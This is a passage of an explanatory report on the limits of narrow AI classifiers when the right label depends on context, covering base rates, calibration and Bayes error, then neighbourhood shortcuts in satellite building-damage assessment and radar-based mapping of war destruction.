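# Whether narrow AI classifiers can judge material whose meaning depends on context

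## What a classifier sees and what it cannot know

A classifier is a computer program that takes an item, such as an email, a photograph or a video, and returns one label from a fixed set. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Relief organisations use classifiers to pick out damaged buildings in satellite images, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. Most classifiers are narrow, meaning that developers train each one for a single labelling task and it receives only the inputs provided for that task.

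Many items can be labeled from their content alone, such as photographs sorted by whether they show a dog. For other items, the right label depends on something the item does not show. A video of soldiers beating a prisoner may be evidence of a crime or a celebration of it, depending on who posted it and why. A building's use may have changed since the last survey while its roof stayed the same. *Context* here means any fact outside the item that changes which label is right, and context is missing when the classifier's input does not contain it. How well classifiers can judge such material depends partly on how people build and use them, and partly on a limit from probability theory that applies to every classifier.

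### From labelled examples to an action

Developers begin with examples that people have labelled by hand. A training program runs the classifier on these examples, compares each output with the label a person gave (the reference label), and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* illustrates the process with pictures of dogs. People label the pictures, and the program develops its own way of picking out the dogs without anyone writing down what a dog looks like. The developers then test the classifier on labelled examples that they held back from training.

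The people who label the material may have more information than the classifier. If they read the captions of a set of videos and the classifier receives only the frames, some of the reference labels depend on facts it cannot recover.

For each item, the classifier usually gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the label is given the input alone. Someone then has to choose a threshold for acting on the score. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, uses the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while 0.95 sends only the first. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam email in the inbox is a false negative. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but lets more spam through,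 so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. A score can also be used to choose among more than two actions. On Meta's platforms, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), classifiers sort content into what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a person for review.

Researchers call a classifier calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 for a label do carry that label. Modern deep networks tend to be overconfident, as *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, but developers can correct much of this by adjusting the scores using held-out examples. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that after such an adjustment, higher confidence went with higher accuracy on new test items too. But calibration describes groups of items,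 so even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.7 doesn't show which three in ten items lack the label.

### When the thing sought is rare

The base rate of a class is the share of all items that actually belong to it, and it strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In an invented town of 10,000 buildings, for example, a storm damages 1% of them, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the damaged buildings and 95% of the intact ones.

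| | Flagged as damaged | Labelled intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Intact | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All buildings | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 flagged buildings, 95 are damaged, which is about 16%. A repair crew that followed the flags would find an intact building about five times out of six. This happens even though the classifier works as it should, because intact buildings outnumber damaged ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are damaged buildings. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The classifier is 95% accurate, but a rule that labeled every building intact would be 99% accurate and find none of the damage.

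In a town where 20% of the buildings are damaged, the same classifier flags 1,900 damaged buildings and 400 intact ones, so 83% of its flags are right. The images may look the same in both towns, and the error rates are the same by assumption. But how far to trust a flag depends on how much damage the storm did overall, which no single image shows. A classifier whose scores were accurate in the heavily damaged town will therefore give scores that are too high in the other one until someone corrects them for the new base rate.

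A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more damaged buildings. If the classifier passed 99% of intact buildings and caught only 80% of damaged ones, it would raise 99 false alarms and 80 correct flags in the town where 1% of buildings are damaged. Nearly half of the flags would then be right, but the classifier would miss 20 damaged buildings instead of 5.

### Narrow classifiers and general models

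A classifier is narrow because its task is fixed at training time. According to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), developers traditionally train moderation classifiers on labels from one policy, so they have to retrain the whole system for every new policy, or even for a shift in the mix of labels. The input is fixed as well. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a moderation model of the same name, criticizes most existing models for giving identical labels "regardless of who is asking or why". Its example is material that would be suitable in a tool for cybersecurity research but could do serious harm on a platform for mental health support.

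A general multimodal model can answer open questions about images and text together. Its operator can put the policy, the caption and what is known about the account into the request, and ask whether anything important is missing. Some models fall between this and a narrow classifier. Shieldstral, which is small by current standards at 3 billion parameters, takes a question in ordinary language along with text, an image or both. It returns a yes or no, as a classifier would, but an operator can change the rule it applies without retraining it.

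The flexibility matters only if somebody uses it, because a general model that receives only a clip has the same input as a narrow classifier. The general model may get more out of the clip, such as by recognising a uniform or a street, because its training covered far more of the world. But it still has no access to the poster's reasons unless it can look them up, in which case it has more input than the classifier.

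### The best accuracy an input allows

Write $X$ for the input, $C$ for the context and $Y$ for the right label. For a given input, $P(y \mid X)$ is the share of items with that input whose right label is $y$. A rule that gets only the input does best by always choosing the label with the largest share. Davenport and Romberg (2017), in lecture notes for a course at Georgia Tech, state this as a theorem for any number of labels: every other rule errs at least as often. The accuracy of the best rule is therefore

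$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y \mid X)\right],$$

the largest share, averaged over all the inputs that turn up. Whatever is left over is the Bayes error, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines as the best achievable error rate for a given distribution of data. It has a practical use as an alarm. If a model's test score reaches or passes the limit, its developers may have trained it on the test items.

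Now let the rule have the context too. The limit becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y \mid X, C)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y \mid X)\right].$$

The inequality holds because a rule that gets both $X$ and $C$ can ignore $C$, so the best such rule can't be worse than the best rule that gets only $X$.

In a hypothetical case, a hundred accounts post the same clip to a platform that allows people to document abuse but forbids them to praise it. Seventy post it to document what happened and 30 to praise it. The classifier receives only the clip, so it gives every copy the same label. It makes 30 errors if it allows them all and 70 if it removes them all, so any rule that gets only the clip makes at least 30. (A rule that removed copies at random could get lucky once, but it would do worse on average, because removing each copy with probability $q$ produces an expected $30 + 40q$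 errors.) Changing the threshold doesn't help, because a perfectly calibrated score for "praise" is 0.30 for every copy. A threshold below that removes all hundred, and a threshold above it removes none.

Suppose the classifier also receives the caption. Of the 70 people documenting abuse, 60 condemn it in their caption, and so do 6 of the 30 admirers, who hope to get past the moderators. The best rule now allows the clips with a condemning caption and removes the rest. It wrongly allows 6 and wrongly removes 10, so the minimum falls from 30 errors to 16. If captions differ less between the two groups, they may not reduce errors at all. For example, if 40 of the 70 and 10 of the 30 write a condemnation, documentation accounts for 80% of the clips with a condemning caption and 60% of the others, so the best rule allows everything and still makes 30 errors. The captions could still help a platform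 decide which copies a person should look at.

More clips of the same kind would make the 70% more exact but would not lower the minimum. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring the uncertainty of classifiers, makes the general point that collecting more examples reduces the uncertainty that comes from having seen too few, while only measuring more features of each example reduces the rest. The added features reduce uncertainty on average but may increase it in a single case. In the paper's example, a flat looks almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which brings the chances closer to even. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the usual definition of uncertainty due to ignorance as the kind that more data removes. It argues that some ignorance goes away only when one changes where the data comes from. For the hundred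 clips, both papers suggest finding out something else about each post.

Context of this sort can be hard to spot in a dataset. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* (Turney) separates primary features, which tell something about the label on their own, from contextual features, which tell something only in combination with others. In recognising spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary and the speaker's accent is contextual. Turney illustrates the distinction with a small table of probabilities in which the label is 1 in half of cases. When the primary feature is present, the chance of a 1 falls to 44%, so the best guess is 0. When the contextual feature is present as well, the chance rises to 53% and the best guess becomes 1. Yet the contextual feature alone leaves the chance at exactly 50%. The full table implies that the primary feature by itself allows 56% accuracy and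 the pair allows 60%. A developer who tested each feature separately and dropped the uninformative ones would lose those four percentage points of accuracy.

### The argument and two replies

Set out in premises, the case against leaving such material to a narrow classifier is short.

1. A classifier's output depends only on its input.
2. For some inputs, the right label depends on a fact outside the input, so two items with the same input can have different right labels.
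3. The classifier gives both items the same label and gets at least one of them wrong.

It follows that some error remains, whatever the training method or the size of the model.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, so the argument depends on premise 2, which is a claim about a particular task and is often false, as with the dogs. Premise 2 also seems to need identical inputs. Reposted videos supply them, but no two satellite images match pixel for pixel. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) starts with an example in which two patients have identical chest X-rays. If a physician can tell which of them has a collapsed lung, the physician must have information that the X-ray lacks, perhaps from examining the patient. The paper then extends the idea to groups of inputs within which no algorithm of a chosen class can usefully predict the outcome, and tests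 whether human judgements still correlate with the outcome inside those groups. Where they do, adding the human judgement provably beats every algorithm in the class.

In their X-ray task, the algorithms were at least as good as the physicians on average, but human judgement still improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. This is good evidence that a person may have something to add even when an algorithm is as accurate on average, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the same point. It is weaker evidence that the algorithms lacked context. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that a physician may do better by knowing facts that are not in the image, or by reading the image in a way that the chosen algorithms cannot express. A better algorithm given the same image could make up for only the second of these.

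The argument also applies to people. A moderator who sees only the clip faces the same 70 and 30 split as the classifier and will make at least 30 errors on average. Human review removes this kind of error only when the reviewer has more information than the classifier had. Even then, the reviewer has to interpret that information, and a report by Cambridge Consultants for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes that interpreting context consistently is hard for both people and automated systems.

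One reply is to add context to the input. *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features* reviews five strategies for using contextual features that were in the machine-learning literature by the 1990s. General models have made this far easier. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, models received a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in slur use, user demographics and other attributes. The larger models' decisions came close to those of 1,854 human participants, although demographic biases persisted. This is strong evidence against older blanket statements that automated tools do poorly on decisions that need context, such as the one in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Do You See What I See?* (2021). How well the tools do depends a good deal on whether they are given that context.

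But the simulated posts came with the relevant facts attached. In real use, somebody has to collect those facts, and no database holds the intentions of everyone who uploads a video. Classifiers also have trouble with exceptions that nobody foresaw. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the surgeon Atul Gawande. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg will predict better whether that person goes. Adding a field for broken legs fixes that case but not the next unforeseen exception.

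The other reply is that the content often predicts the context well enough. If 97 of the 100 accounts had posted the clip in praise, the minimum would be 3 errors, and a platform might reasonably accept them. Iakovlev and Liang support a version of this with a theorem. They compare a machine that uses the same long list of facts about everyone with a human evaluator who learns fewer facts, chosen to suit the individual. If someone who wants an accurate judgement has no idea in advance which of the unusual facts matter, the expected benefit of the tailored facts shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows, and they should prefer the machine. Under mild conditions, with the human learning 10% of the facts and the machine 90%, a total of 14 facts is enough to make the machine the better choice.

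The theorem can fail when few facts are relevant, or when people know beforehand which ones are, and the paper examines both possibilities. It leaves aside cases in which the human has information that the algorithm cannot get. Moderating a war video seems to meet all three conditions. The decision depends mostly on the poster's purpose, every moderator knows this, and the file does not contain that purpose. The theorem is therefore a good argument for giving a classifier many inputs, but a weak defence of one that gets only the clip. A platform can learn that the split is as favourable as 97 to 3 only by finding out the context for a sample of posts. It would have to do this again from time to time, because the split changes as soon as human rights groups start to share the same clip.

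### Four ways in which context goes wrong

Errors that look alike can have different causes and need different fixes. In the example of the hundred clips, the context is missing from the input, so retraining on more clips would not help. The remedy is another source of information or a person who has one.

A model can also fail to use context it has been given. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that take images and text on 2,166 moderation cases, 1,248 of which could not be decided without knowing the audience or the purpose of the post. Given the policy, the image and the text, the models had to say whether each case was decidable. The best model scored 64.5 out of 100 on a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight, however rare it is, while human experts scored 88.9. The researchers then supplied the missing facts, such as that the audience was children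 or the purpose was medical, and counted a case as resolved only if a model answered correctly under every version of the context. The best model resolved 35.4% of cases and the experts 84.2%. This count is much harsher than scoring each answer separately, because a model that gives the same answer whatever the audience will be right for some versions but still fail the case. Small open models achieved both top scores, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Better training can correct a failure to use context, but it cannot supply context that is missing.

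A classifier can rely too much on context by learning a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right label in the training data without determining it. Damaged buildings mostly stand among other damaged buildings, so the state of the street is a good clue to the state of a house. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, found that labels often flipped when they moved a building into a different neighbourhood without altering its pixels. But removing the surroundings from the image lowered one model's score from 0.785 to 0.744, where the maximum is 1. Whether the surroundings are proper evidence also depends on the disaster. After a flood they are, because the official damage scale counts water around a building as damage.

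Finally, the context may be on record but out of date. The classifier itself can be outdated. New America, an American think tank, recounts how Twitter's search returned few results for hashtags such as #gay and #bisexual, which the company blamed on an outdated algorithm that treated them as potentially offensive. A record that the classifier or its operators rely on can also be outdated. Suppose a register lists 100 buildings as warehouses, but families have since moved into 10 of them and the roofs look the same from above. A system that treats the register as current will label all 100 as warehouses, and its scores will not distinguish the 10 errors. The inequality above still holds, because an ideal rule would account for how often the register is wrong and give each building a score of 0.9. In practice, a rule can make that correction only if someone has checked a sample of the entries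 on the ground, and it can identify the doubtful ones only if the register also shows when each entry was last confirmed.

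## Building damage after disasters: judging a house by its neighbours

After an earthquake or a hurricane, relief agencies need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly. Inspecting them on foot is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers train classifiers to assess the damage from satellite images. In one common setup, the classifier receives one image from before the disaster, one from after it and the outline of each building, and it returns a damage level for each building. The images also show the houses next door, so the input already contains much of the relevant context. The classifiers' errors come largely from relying too much on those neighbouring houses.

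### The xBD dataset and its damage scale

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) presented the public dataset on which much of this research depends. The dataset covers 19 disasters, including earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires, and contains 850,736 building outlines. Annotators drew the outlines on the pre-disaster image, laid them over the post-disaster image and gave each building one of four damage levels.

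| Level | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burning or harm to the structure or roof |
| Minor damage | Partial burning, missing roof elements or cracks; water around the building or a volcanic flow nearby |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof; an encroaching volcanic flow, or water or mud all round |
| Destroyed | Scorching, complete collapse or disappearance; water or mud over part or all of the building |

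Specialists from NASA, the US disaster agency FEMA and the California Air National Guard checked a random sample of the labels and found 2–3% wrong. But a label that people agree on from an image can still be wrong about the building. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared labels from satellite and drone images for 15,814 buildings in the paths of three hurricanes. Both sets used the xBD scale, yet they disagreed on 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed less damage. Without inspections on the ground, the researchers couldn't tell which label was right, and both may be wrong where a flood has ruined a house whose roof looks fine. A classifier's score on xBD therefore measures how well it reproduces people's judgements of images, which may differ from what an inspector would find.

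The usual score is called macro-F1. For one damage level, let $TP$ be the number of buildings that the classifier correctly gives that level, $FP$ the number it wrongly gives that level, and $FN$ the number of buildings at that level that it misses. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

which is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when the classifier finds none of the buildings at that level. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four results, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. On xBD, a rule that always answered "no damage" would be 75% accurate, but its $F_1$ would be 0.86 for that level and 0 for the other three, for a macro-F1 of only 0.21.

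### Why neighbours are useful evidence

Neighbouring houses usually go through the same wind or shaking and are often built the same way, so the state of a street is a good clue to the state of a house on it. Hasan and Yeum (2026), in *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, start from the idea that "buildings rarely fail in isolation". Their model links each building to its 16 nearest neighbours and learns, for each type of disaster, how much weight to give neighbours at different distances. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.873, compared with 0.822 for a version that classified each building from its own patch of the image. On disasters left out of training, scores were much lower, but using neighbours still raised the score from 0.433 to 0.503. Hasan and Yeum warn that forcing neighbours to agree can introduce bias where damage is only weakly clustered.

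An earlier experiment, *xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), showed how strong that bias could be. It tested the five best entries from xView2, a competition based on xBD, on scenes from the 2018 earthquake and tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, edited so that a single damaged building stood in an otherwise intact view. The fourth-placed entry had an $F_1$ of about 0.83 for destroyed buildings on ordinary xBD images, but none of the five exceeded 0.11 on the edited ones. When the researchers damaged a different building in the same scene, the fourth-placed entry's map of likely damage hardly changed unless that building was the largest.

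Melamed and colleagues also found 45 real damaged buildings in intact surroundings. The fourth-placed entry failed to detect them. After extra training on the pasted examples, its $F_1$ rose from 0 to 0.508 for major damage and from 0 to 0.192 for destroyed buildings. The fix looked promising, but 45 buildings from one disaster are a small test, and the extra training examples came from the same disaster.

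### Sorting buildings by agreement with their neighbours

Guo and colleagues studied the problem using all 53,850 labelled buildings in the xBD test set. They defined a building's neighbours as all other buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres, in the same image, and grouped the buildings by how much each one's reference label agreed with its neighbours' labels. Then they ran nine models, including the xView2 winner and the graph model of Hasan and Yeum.

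| Group | Definition | Buildings | Results of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement | At least 75% of neighbours have the same level | 43,056 | 94–96% given the right level |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 | 50–68% called damaged |
| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 | 57–78% called intact |
| Different level | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 | 38–47% given the right level |
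| Mixed | None of the other groups | 2,216 | Not scored separately |
| No neighbours | No building within 64 pixels | 6,636 | Not scored separately |

The models had similar macro-F1 scores, from 0.786 to 0.822, and all did well on buildings in the same condition as their neighbours. But each missed between a third and a half of the isolated damaged buildings, even though any damage level counted as a detection. The models that found the most isolated damage also tended to misclassify the most intact houses among ruins as damaged. Strong Baseline, for example, detected 68% of the isolated damaged buildings but correctly classified only 61% of the isolated intact ones. Some of the differences between models therefore come from how readily each one classifies buildings as damaged, which an operator could also change by adjusting a threshold.

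These results don't yet prove that the neighbours caused the errors. A lone damaged house might be harder to recognise, perhaps because it has only a small hole in its roof, while a flattened block has rubble everywhere. Some of the misses among the 704 may also be labelling mistakes. If annotators wrongly marked 1 in 200 of 40,000 intact houses on intact streets as damaged, the dataset would contain 200 "isolated damaged" buildings that were really intact, and a model that correctly called them intact would be marked wrong.

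### Moving a building to another street

Guo and colleagues moved buildings between scenes to separate the effect of the neighbours from the appearance of the building. They took 500 damaged buildings whose neighbours shared their damage level and 500 intact buildings from intact areas. They cut out each building with a 4-pixel rim and, without changing its pixels, pasted it onto vacant ground in another scene, in both the earlier and the later image. Each new site had at least four labelled buildings nearby. These neighbours were all intact if the moved building was damaged, and all had major damage or were destroyed if it was intact.

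The researchers ran this test on the seven models that locate buildings themselves, and reported results for disasters other than floods. The models still called only 11–23% of the damaged buildings damaged after the researchers moved them to intact neighbourhoods, but called 73–87% of the intact buildings damaged after the reverse move. The researchers also erased buildings and left only their ruined surroundings, and the models still assigned damage to 56–89% of the empty sites.

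This is strong evidence of a shortcut. A pasted building might look odd for other reasons, such as a visible seam or a difference in light, but that alone would not explain why the errors changed direction with the neighbours. As a control, a model that received only the building and its rim called 90–91% of the moved damaged buildings damaged and only 4–5% of the moved intact ones, so the pixels still contained the evidence needed for the right answer. Mistakes in the reference labels also matter less here, because the moved buildings came from streets where their labels fitted in with those around them.

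The relocation rates shouldn't be read as error rates for real disasters, though. The models found 50–68% of the real isolated damage but only 11–23% of the isolated damage created by moving buildings. One likely reason is that a real building could count as isolated with almost a quarter of its neighbours damaged, whereas the test sites for damaged buildings had no damaged neighbours. Moving a building also leaves behind any debris beyond its rim. The test didn't include the two models that take building outlines as input, so we don't know how much their answers would change after a move. They did only slightly better than the others on real buildings whose condition differed from their neighbours', so outlines alone don't seem to solve the problem.

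### What happens when the surroundings are removed

The building-only model is almost unaffected by relocation, but it has a lower overall score, as the previous section mentioned, and was no better at detecting isolated damage. It detected 57% of the isolated damaged buildings, against 58% for a similar model that also received the surroundings. Even among isolated buildings that were completely destroyed, it missed 38–46%, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings surrounded by other destroyed buildings.

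The neighbours cannot have caused those misses, because they were not in the input. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training data has too few examples of isolated damage (4,742), and that such damage may look different from widespread destruction. A house hit by a falling tree, for example, does not resemble one in a flattened district. If this is right, a developer has to deal with the shortcut and the shortage of examples separately.

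Most of the loss in overall score came from floods. Cropping out the surroundings lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on flood events and by only 0.01 on the rest, because the damage scale counts water around a building as damage, and an image of the roof alone can't show that water. For floods, the crop removes context that the label depends on, which lowers the best accuracy any model could reach.

The scale lists water surrounding a structure under minor damage and a building surrounded by water or mud under major damage, so annotators have little basis for choosing between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions broad enough for every disaster produce some inconsistent labels. The scale also counts a nearby volcanic flow as minor damage, so the surroundings are part of the label for volcanic eruptions as well as floods, but Guo and colleagues treat only floods as an exception.

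### Combining three models

Guo and colleagues propose keeping the existing model and adding two more. One is the building-only model. The other also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples the researchers swapped them for those of another building from the same disaster and kept the original label. Half of the substitute surroundings came from damaged buildings. The swap breaks the link between the state of the street and the correct label, so the model gains less by relying on the street. Because buildings whose condition differs from their neighbours' are rare, the researchers also made them appear five times as often in this model's training.

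For a building $x$, each of the three models gives a probability $p_k(c \mid x)$ to every damage level $c$. The combined system multiplies the three probabilities for each level and chooses the level with the largest product:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \prod_{k=1}^{3} p_k(c \mid x).$$

In an invented case with two levels, damaged and intact, the existing model gives a house on an intact street a 0.3 chance of damage, the building-only model gives it 0.9, and the model trained on swapped surroundings gives it 0.6. The product is $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.162$ for damaged and $0.7 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.028$ for intact, so the system labels the house "damaged". If the building-only model had given 0.6 instead, the products would have been 0.108 and 0.112, and the label would have been "intact". A high enough probability from the building-only model can therefore outweigh the evidence from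 an intact street.

For floods, the system uses the existing model alone. Without this rule, the addition lowered the flood scores of five of the nine models. Someone has to tell the system what kind of disaster occurred, but anyone who orders a damage map knows that.

The researchers compared several alternatives, including an ordinary model that receives each building with its surroundings and a version retrained on the pasted buildings of xFBD. They also included a combination of three ordinary models, because averaging or multiplying the outputs of several models often helps, whichever models are used.

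| Model | Macro-F1 | Isolated damaged buildings called damaged | Isolated intact buildings called intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.785 | 58.4% | 75.4% |
| Building only | 0.744 | 56.6% | 83.5% |
| Trained on swapped surroundings | 0.765 | 67.4% | 72.0% |
| Three ordinary models combined | 0.799 | 59.1% | 75.7% |
| Ordinary model retrained on xFBD | 0.773 | 60.7% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary model with the two additions | 0.796 | 60.7% | 79.5% |

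The three ordinary models achieved a slightly higher macro-F1 than the proposed combination but improved little on the exceptions, so the combination's gain on those comes from what its added models learned. Retraining on xFBD was a poor fix because the model mostly learned to recognise the composites. It detected 88% of the pasted buildings, but on real ones it found only slightly more isolated damage and raised more false alarms. This result is stronger evidence than the improvement that Melamed and colleagues saw on their 45 buildings, because it covers all the disasters in xBD and counts both kinds of error.

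With the two additions, macro-F1 rose by 0.003 to 0.021 across all nine models. In the relocation test, the share of intact buildings classified as damaged when placed among ruins fell from 73–87% to 27–44%. The share of damaged buildings still recognised as damaged when placed on intact streets rose from 11–23% to 42–54%. Despite these large improvements, the systems still misclassified roughly half of the relocated damaged buildings.

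The benefit for real isolated damage was smaller. Detection improved by 8 percentage points for the weakest model but fell slightly for three of the others, and every combined system missed more than a third of these buildings. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms about intact houses. Damage was even harder to detect in radar images, which agencies use when cloud hides the ground. On BRIGHT, a dataset that pairs ordinary images from before a disaster with radar images from after it, the combined systems found only 7–11% of isolated damage. The building-only model found 12%, so the radar signal from a single damaged building may be too weak.

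Guo and colleagues also tested three of the systems on İslahiye, a Turkish town that the 2023 earthquakes damaged heavily and that was not in the training data. Before the additions, one model found 1.4% of the destroyed buildings and the other two found about 31%. Afterwards, the three found between 32% and 42%, still far too few to replace a survey. Relying on surroundings can also cause errors where no neighbour is damaged. On the outskirts, fresh snow had changed the look of the ground around 38 intact buildings, and one model misclassified 11 of them as damaged before the additions and 2 afterwards.

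### Why one overall score misses the failure

The group sizes explain how these models could score so well. A rule that ignored each building and copied the most common damage level among its neighbours would get all 43,056 buildings in agreement right, which is 91% of the buildings that have any neighbours. It would get essentially all of the 1,942 isolated and different-level buildings wrong. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it needs the neighbours' true labels, but it shows how much of the test set a model can get right without judging the building itself.

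Improvements on the exceptions also have little effect on overall accuracy. If a model misses 40% of the 704 isolated damaged buildings, correcting all 282 errors would raise its overall accuracy by half a percentage point. Macro-F1 gives more weight to rare damage levels, but it still counts a destroyed house on a destroyed street as much as one surrounded by intact houses. The xView2 winner had the highest macro-F1 of the nine models but ranked fifth on its average result for isolated damaged and isolated intact buildings.

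Cioppa, Blua and colleagues argue more broadly, in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), that researchers use the same name for different tasks. Some classify a cropped image as damaged or not, some label every pixel, and others find each building and assign it a damage level. The number of levels varies too. A high score on one version may not predict a high score on another. When Melamed and colleagues rescored the five xView2 entries by building instead of by pixel, entries with competition scores of 0.73 to 0.81 had an $F_1$ of only 0.33 to 0.40 for destroyed buildings. The entries often merged adjacent houses into one large patch of damage, which barely lowers a pixel-based score but makes it impossible to count homes.

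The xView2 score gives 30% of its weight to locating buildings and 70% to the harmonic mean of the four $F_1$ values, whereas macro-F1 is their ordinary average. The rule that labels every building "no damage" has a macro-F1 of 0.21 but a harmonic mean of 0, because a single zero makes the harmonic mean zero.

Cioppa and colleagues also object to relying on $F_1$. It leaves out the items that a classifier correctly rejects, so its value depends on which class one looks for. In the previous section's invented town, where a storm damaged 1% of the buildings, the classifier has an $F_1$ of 0.28 if the class is "damaged" and 0.97 if it is "intact". They add that when a whole field optimises one score, its methods tend to become alike. In one earthquake competition the results were so close that the organisers recognised the top four entries. Cioppa and colleagues recommend using several scores,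 chosen to suit the map's intended use, since a rescue team may accept false alarms that an insurer would not.

This is sensible advice, but more scores would not expose the shortcut if they all pooled the same buildings. Precision, recall and accuracy can all look good while a model judges each house by its neighbours. Evaluators also need to score separately the buildings whose damage differs from that of their neighbours. Guo and colleagues did this, and they recommend that future benchmarks report those results and the relocation rates next to the overall score.

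The labels need the same scrutiny, since according to Cioppa and colleagues, annotators sometimes mark a building as "possibly damaged" because of nearby debris or damage to a neighbouring building. That may be a reasonable warning to a rescue team. But a classifier trained on such labels would learn to judge a building by its surroundings, and a test against the same labels would count those judgements as correct.

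### Isolated damage in war

The shortcut matters more where more of the damage is isolated. In xBD's non-flood disasters, 10% of damaged buildings have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in İslahiye. A model that found 60% of these isolated damaged buildings and 95% of the others would find 91.5% of all damaged buildings in a disaster with the xBD proportion, but 80% in one like İslahiye.

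War often produces this kind of damage, because a missile or shell can destroy one building and leave the rest of the street standing. In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020) divided the populated area of Aleppo into small image patches. In September 2016, after years of bombardment, only 2.8% of the patches contained a building that United Nations analysts had marked as destroyed, and the destruction was widely dispersed. In *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) also contrast the local, clustered damage of most natural disasters with the scattered damage that builds up over a long war.

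In war, the damage around a house is still a useful guide to whether the house itself was damaged. Dietrich and colleagues estimate that the first two years of the full-scale invasion damaged about 2.7% of Ukraine's buildings but 42.6% of those in the municipality of Bakhmut. Errors on individual buildings may partly cancel out in an estimate of how many people need shelter. They matter much more to an investigator who wants to know whether a particular clinic was hit, or to a family whose house is the only one on the street without a roof. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested their remedy in war, where they expect damage to be mostly isolated, and a model transferred from disasters to war could keep judging houses by their neighbours.

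## Destruction in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan: detecting change without knowing its cause

A war can damage a city for years, so one pair of before-and-after images gives little idea of when each building fell. Jamon Van Den Hoek, a geographer at Oregon State University whose group maps war damage, told Deen Sharp in a December 2025 interview for *Middle East Report* that nobody can inspect every image of every place by eye. The group's programs instead look for changes that would be unexpected in an undisturbed building. They mostly use radar satellites, which can record the ground at night and through cloud. Radar is good at detecting that a building has changed, but an airstrike, an accident and a demolition can all produce the same signal.

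### How radar registers a ruined building

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites send microwave pulses to the ground and record the echoes, and anyone can download the images for free. Each pixel holds the echo's strength (amplitude) and the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives (phase).

Destruction can raise or lower the amplitude of the echo. The wall of a free-standing house and the ground beside it form a corner that bounces the pulse back to the satellite, so the echo weakens when the house collapses into rubble. The flat roof of a warehouse reflects most of the pulse away like a mirror, so its collapse may strengthen the echo.

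Phase responds to much smaller changes, because the waves are only 5.6 centimetres long. A program compares two images from almost the same position in orbit and computes their coherence, a measure of similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma = \frac{\left|\sum_i S_1(i)\,S_2^*(i)\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i |S_1(i)|^2 \,\sum_i |S_2(i)|^2}}$$

Here $S_1(i)$ and $S_2(i)$ are complex numbers that hold the amplitude and phase of pixel $i$ on the two dates. The asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, and the sums run over a small window of pixels. If the ground hasn't changed, the phase differences across the window are similar, the terms add up and the coherence is close to 1. If a building has turned to rubble, the differences vary at random, the terms largely cancel and the coherence drops. Snow, growing plants and repairs can also lower coherence.

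This sensitivity comes with a loss of detail. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2024) reports that computing coherence enlarges the pixels from 10 metres across to 40, and that 98% of the buildings in its test data are smaller than a 40-metre pixel. It therefore proposes a method that uses only amplitude.

### The Pixel-Wise T-Test

A user of the Pixel-Wise T-Test first chooses two periods. The reference period is usually the year before the war, with about 30 images, so that snow and other seasonal changes count as normal variation. The later period lasts two months and has about five images.

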